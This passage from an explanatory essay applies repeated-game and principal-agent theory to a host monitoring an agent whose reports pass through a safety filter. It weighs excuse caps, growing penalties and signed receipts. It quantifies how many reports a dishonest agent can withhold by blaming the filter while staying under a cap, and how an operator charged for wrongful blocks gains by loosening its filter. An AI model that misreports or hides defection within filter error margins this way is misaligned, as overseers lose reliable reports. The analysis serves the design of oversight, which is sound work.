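Radner makes B grow in proportion to R raised to a power between ½ and 1. The effect of bad luck grows only with √R, so an honest worker almost never fails a long enough review. B also shrinks as a share of R, so a lazy worker has less slack per task in a longer review. Suppose the power is ¾ and the host allows a margin of 20 missing reports in 1,000. In 100,000 reports the margin would be about 630, or 0.6% of the total instead of 2%. An honest bank's risk of failing would fall from about 0.2% to almost zero.

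Radner proves that both sides can get as close as they like to the results of full trust if they care enough about the future. An exchange with a known last day is harder to sustain, because the threat of punishment disappears at the end. For that case, *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) uses an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain more than a small amount by changing its behaviour. Such equilibria exist if the exchange lasts long enough.

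A late penalty has less effect on an impatient agent. If the exchange had a 0.1% chance of ending each morning, a penalty 1,000 mornings away would have only 37% of its full weight.

### Rationing excuses

A cap on excuses limits how often the bank can blame the filter. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) develops the general theory. In one of its examples, two people vote on many questions. If they voted on only one, each would claim to care strongly to get their way. Instead, each may claim strong feelings only as often as such feelings normally occur. A false claim then leaves a voter with one fewer claim for the questions they do care strongly about, so each voter does best by being as truthful as the limit allows.

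They trace the idea to Townsend's 1982 work, which is closer to the bank's case. In it, a person with an uncertain income shares risk with someone whose income is steady, and can claim to have had a bad year. Limiting the number of such claims makes the outcome nearly efficient. If the bank can blame the filter only 50 times in 1,000 mornings, each false excuse may likewise leave it without an excuse for a real block.

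In Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme, people must use exactly their budget, which forces honest people to make some false claims. Because the true number of blocks varies, a bank with a budget of exactly 50 excuses for 1,000 mornings would have to misreport an average of 5.5 of them. For 100,000 mornings and a proportionally larger budget, the average would be 55, a tenth of the share. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the published article but confirms that the fraction of lies approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

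The theory fits the bank imperfectly. People in the scheme know all their preferences before they make any claims, whereas the bank learns about blocks one morning at a time. The scheme also requires knowing how often each preference occurs, just as the host must know ε to set a fair cap. But the host may need to know less about the bank's motives. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a decision maker who relies on information from someone with different interests, and finds that it is optimal to fix how often each decision may be taken, even when those interests are uncertain.

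### A limit for 1,000 reports

The table uses the binomial distribution to show how three possible limits would work when the filter blocks 5% of reports. The dishonest agent counts real blocks during the run and uses up the rest of the limit at the end.

| Failures allowed in 1,000 | Chance that an honest agent exceeds the limit | Average number a dishonest agent can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 3 |
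| 61 | 5% | 11 |
| 70 | 0.2% | 20 |

A limit equal to the expected number of blocks allows almost no cheating, but it punishes nearly half of all honest agents. A limit of 70 almost never punishes one, and the host would lose about 61 points, or 2% of its total, from the 20 reports this limit leaves unprotected. The hidden defector from the earlier examples, which causes 97.5 failures on average, would exceed 70 more than 99% of the time.

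The penalty determines how harsh these limits are. If the host waits until the end of the review, a bank could withhold all 1,000 reports, averaging 4.80 points instead of 2.95. Cancelling that gain would take about 950 mornings of mutual defection, at 1 point each. If the host stops cooperating as soon as the bank exceeds the limit, 70 mornings are enough. The next table shows what an honest bank would average under each penalty, assuming that only the bank is under review.

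| Failures allowed | Penalty of 950 mornings after the review | Penalty of 70 mornings as soon as the limit is exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.35 | 2.88 |
| 61 | 2.86 | 2.94 |
| 70 | 2.94 | 2.95 |

Radner points out that under all-or-nothing reviews, a worker who has already met the quota has no reason to keep trying, and neither does one who can no longer reach it. A bank with only 40 failures near the end of the year can use up its allowance, while one that had 60 blocks by mid-year might as well cheat once more, take the punishment and start again. Radner suggests rewarding success beyond the quota and making the penalty grow with the shortfall.

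It is easy to add a growing penalty to a cap. Suppose the bank loses no points for its first 50 failures and 2 points for each one after that. An honest bank would still exceed the cap almost half the time, but usually by only a few reports. It would lose about 5.5 points per 1,000 mornings, compared with 100 under strict liability. The agent that keeps a tally could still withhold only about three reports without penalty.

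This version is also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of ε. If the filter's true error rate were 6%, an honest bank would be charged about 21 points. Under an all-or-nothing review, the same bank would exceed a limit of 70 about 8% of the time and a limit of 50 about 90% of the time.

Keeping the count secret may help less than expected. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compare arrangements where only a principal or mediator sees the results with arrangements where everyone does. Keeping the results private allows better outcomes, but under their assumptions the gains are "small", because inefficiency shrinks at a similar rate in both cases as players become more patient.

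The host could combine a cap with signed receipts, charging for every missing report without a receipt and applying the cap to those with one. The bank would then be charged each time it simply withheld a report, and provoked blocks would count toward the cap along with real ones. The host wouldn't need to read any blocked reports, but it would still need a reasonable estimate of the filter's error rate.

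### Who pays for a bad filter?

An honest bank can object that it is being charged for the mistakes of a filter it didn't build and perhaps didn't choose. The objection is strongest under strict liability, where the bank is charged for every block, and especially if the bank reports on dangerous subjects. With a 20% error rate and a charge of 2 points per block, such a bank would lose 400 points per 1,000 mornings without having done anything wrong.

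The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the loss. The host loses about 3.05 points for each missing report and has even less influence over the bank's filter than the bank does. The bank can change providers, write clearer reports, or negotiate a contract that makes the developer pay for wrongful blocks. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.05% would save 99 points per 1,000 mornings, so whoever bears the charge has a reason to want a more accurate filter.

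But the payer has the same reason to want a weaker filter. In the tests by Ray described earlier, one filter's rate of wrongful blocks fell from 58% to 9% when its target for missed violations rose from 10% to 30%. At 2 points per wrongful block, that change would save 980 points per 1,000 harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 were harmful and the filter missed violations at exactly its target rates, the change would let through one more harmful action per 5,000 actions. An operator that paid for wrongful blocks would save about 4,900 points for each additional harmful action. The victim of that action might be neither the bank nor the host.

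A charge for blocks therefore needs to be paired with a measure that discourages the operator from loosening its filter to avoid the charge. Liability for the harm the filter lets through could do this, but only if victims can trace the harm to the filter and the payment is large enough. Alternatively, an outside tester could regularly check that the filter stops a required share of known attacks. Charging only for blocks above a cap also reduces the temptation, because the operator saves nothing by removing blocks below the cap. For the same reason, the operator has little incentive to improve a filter that already stays below the cap.
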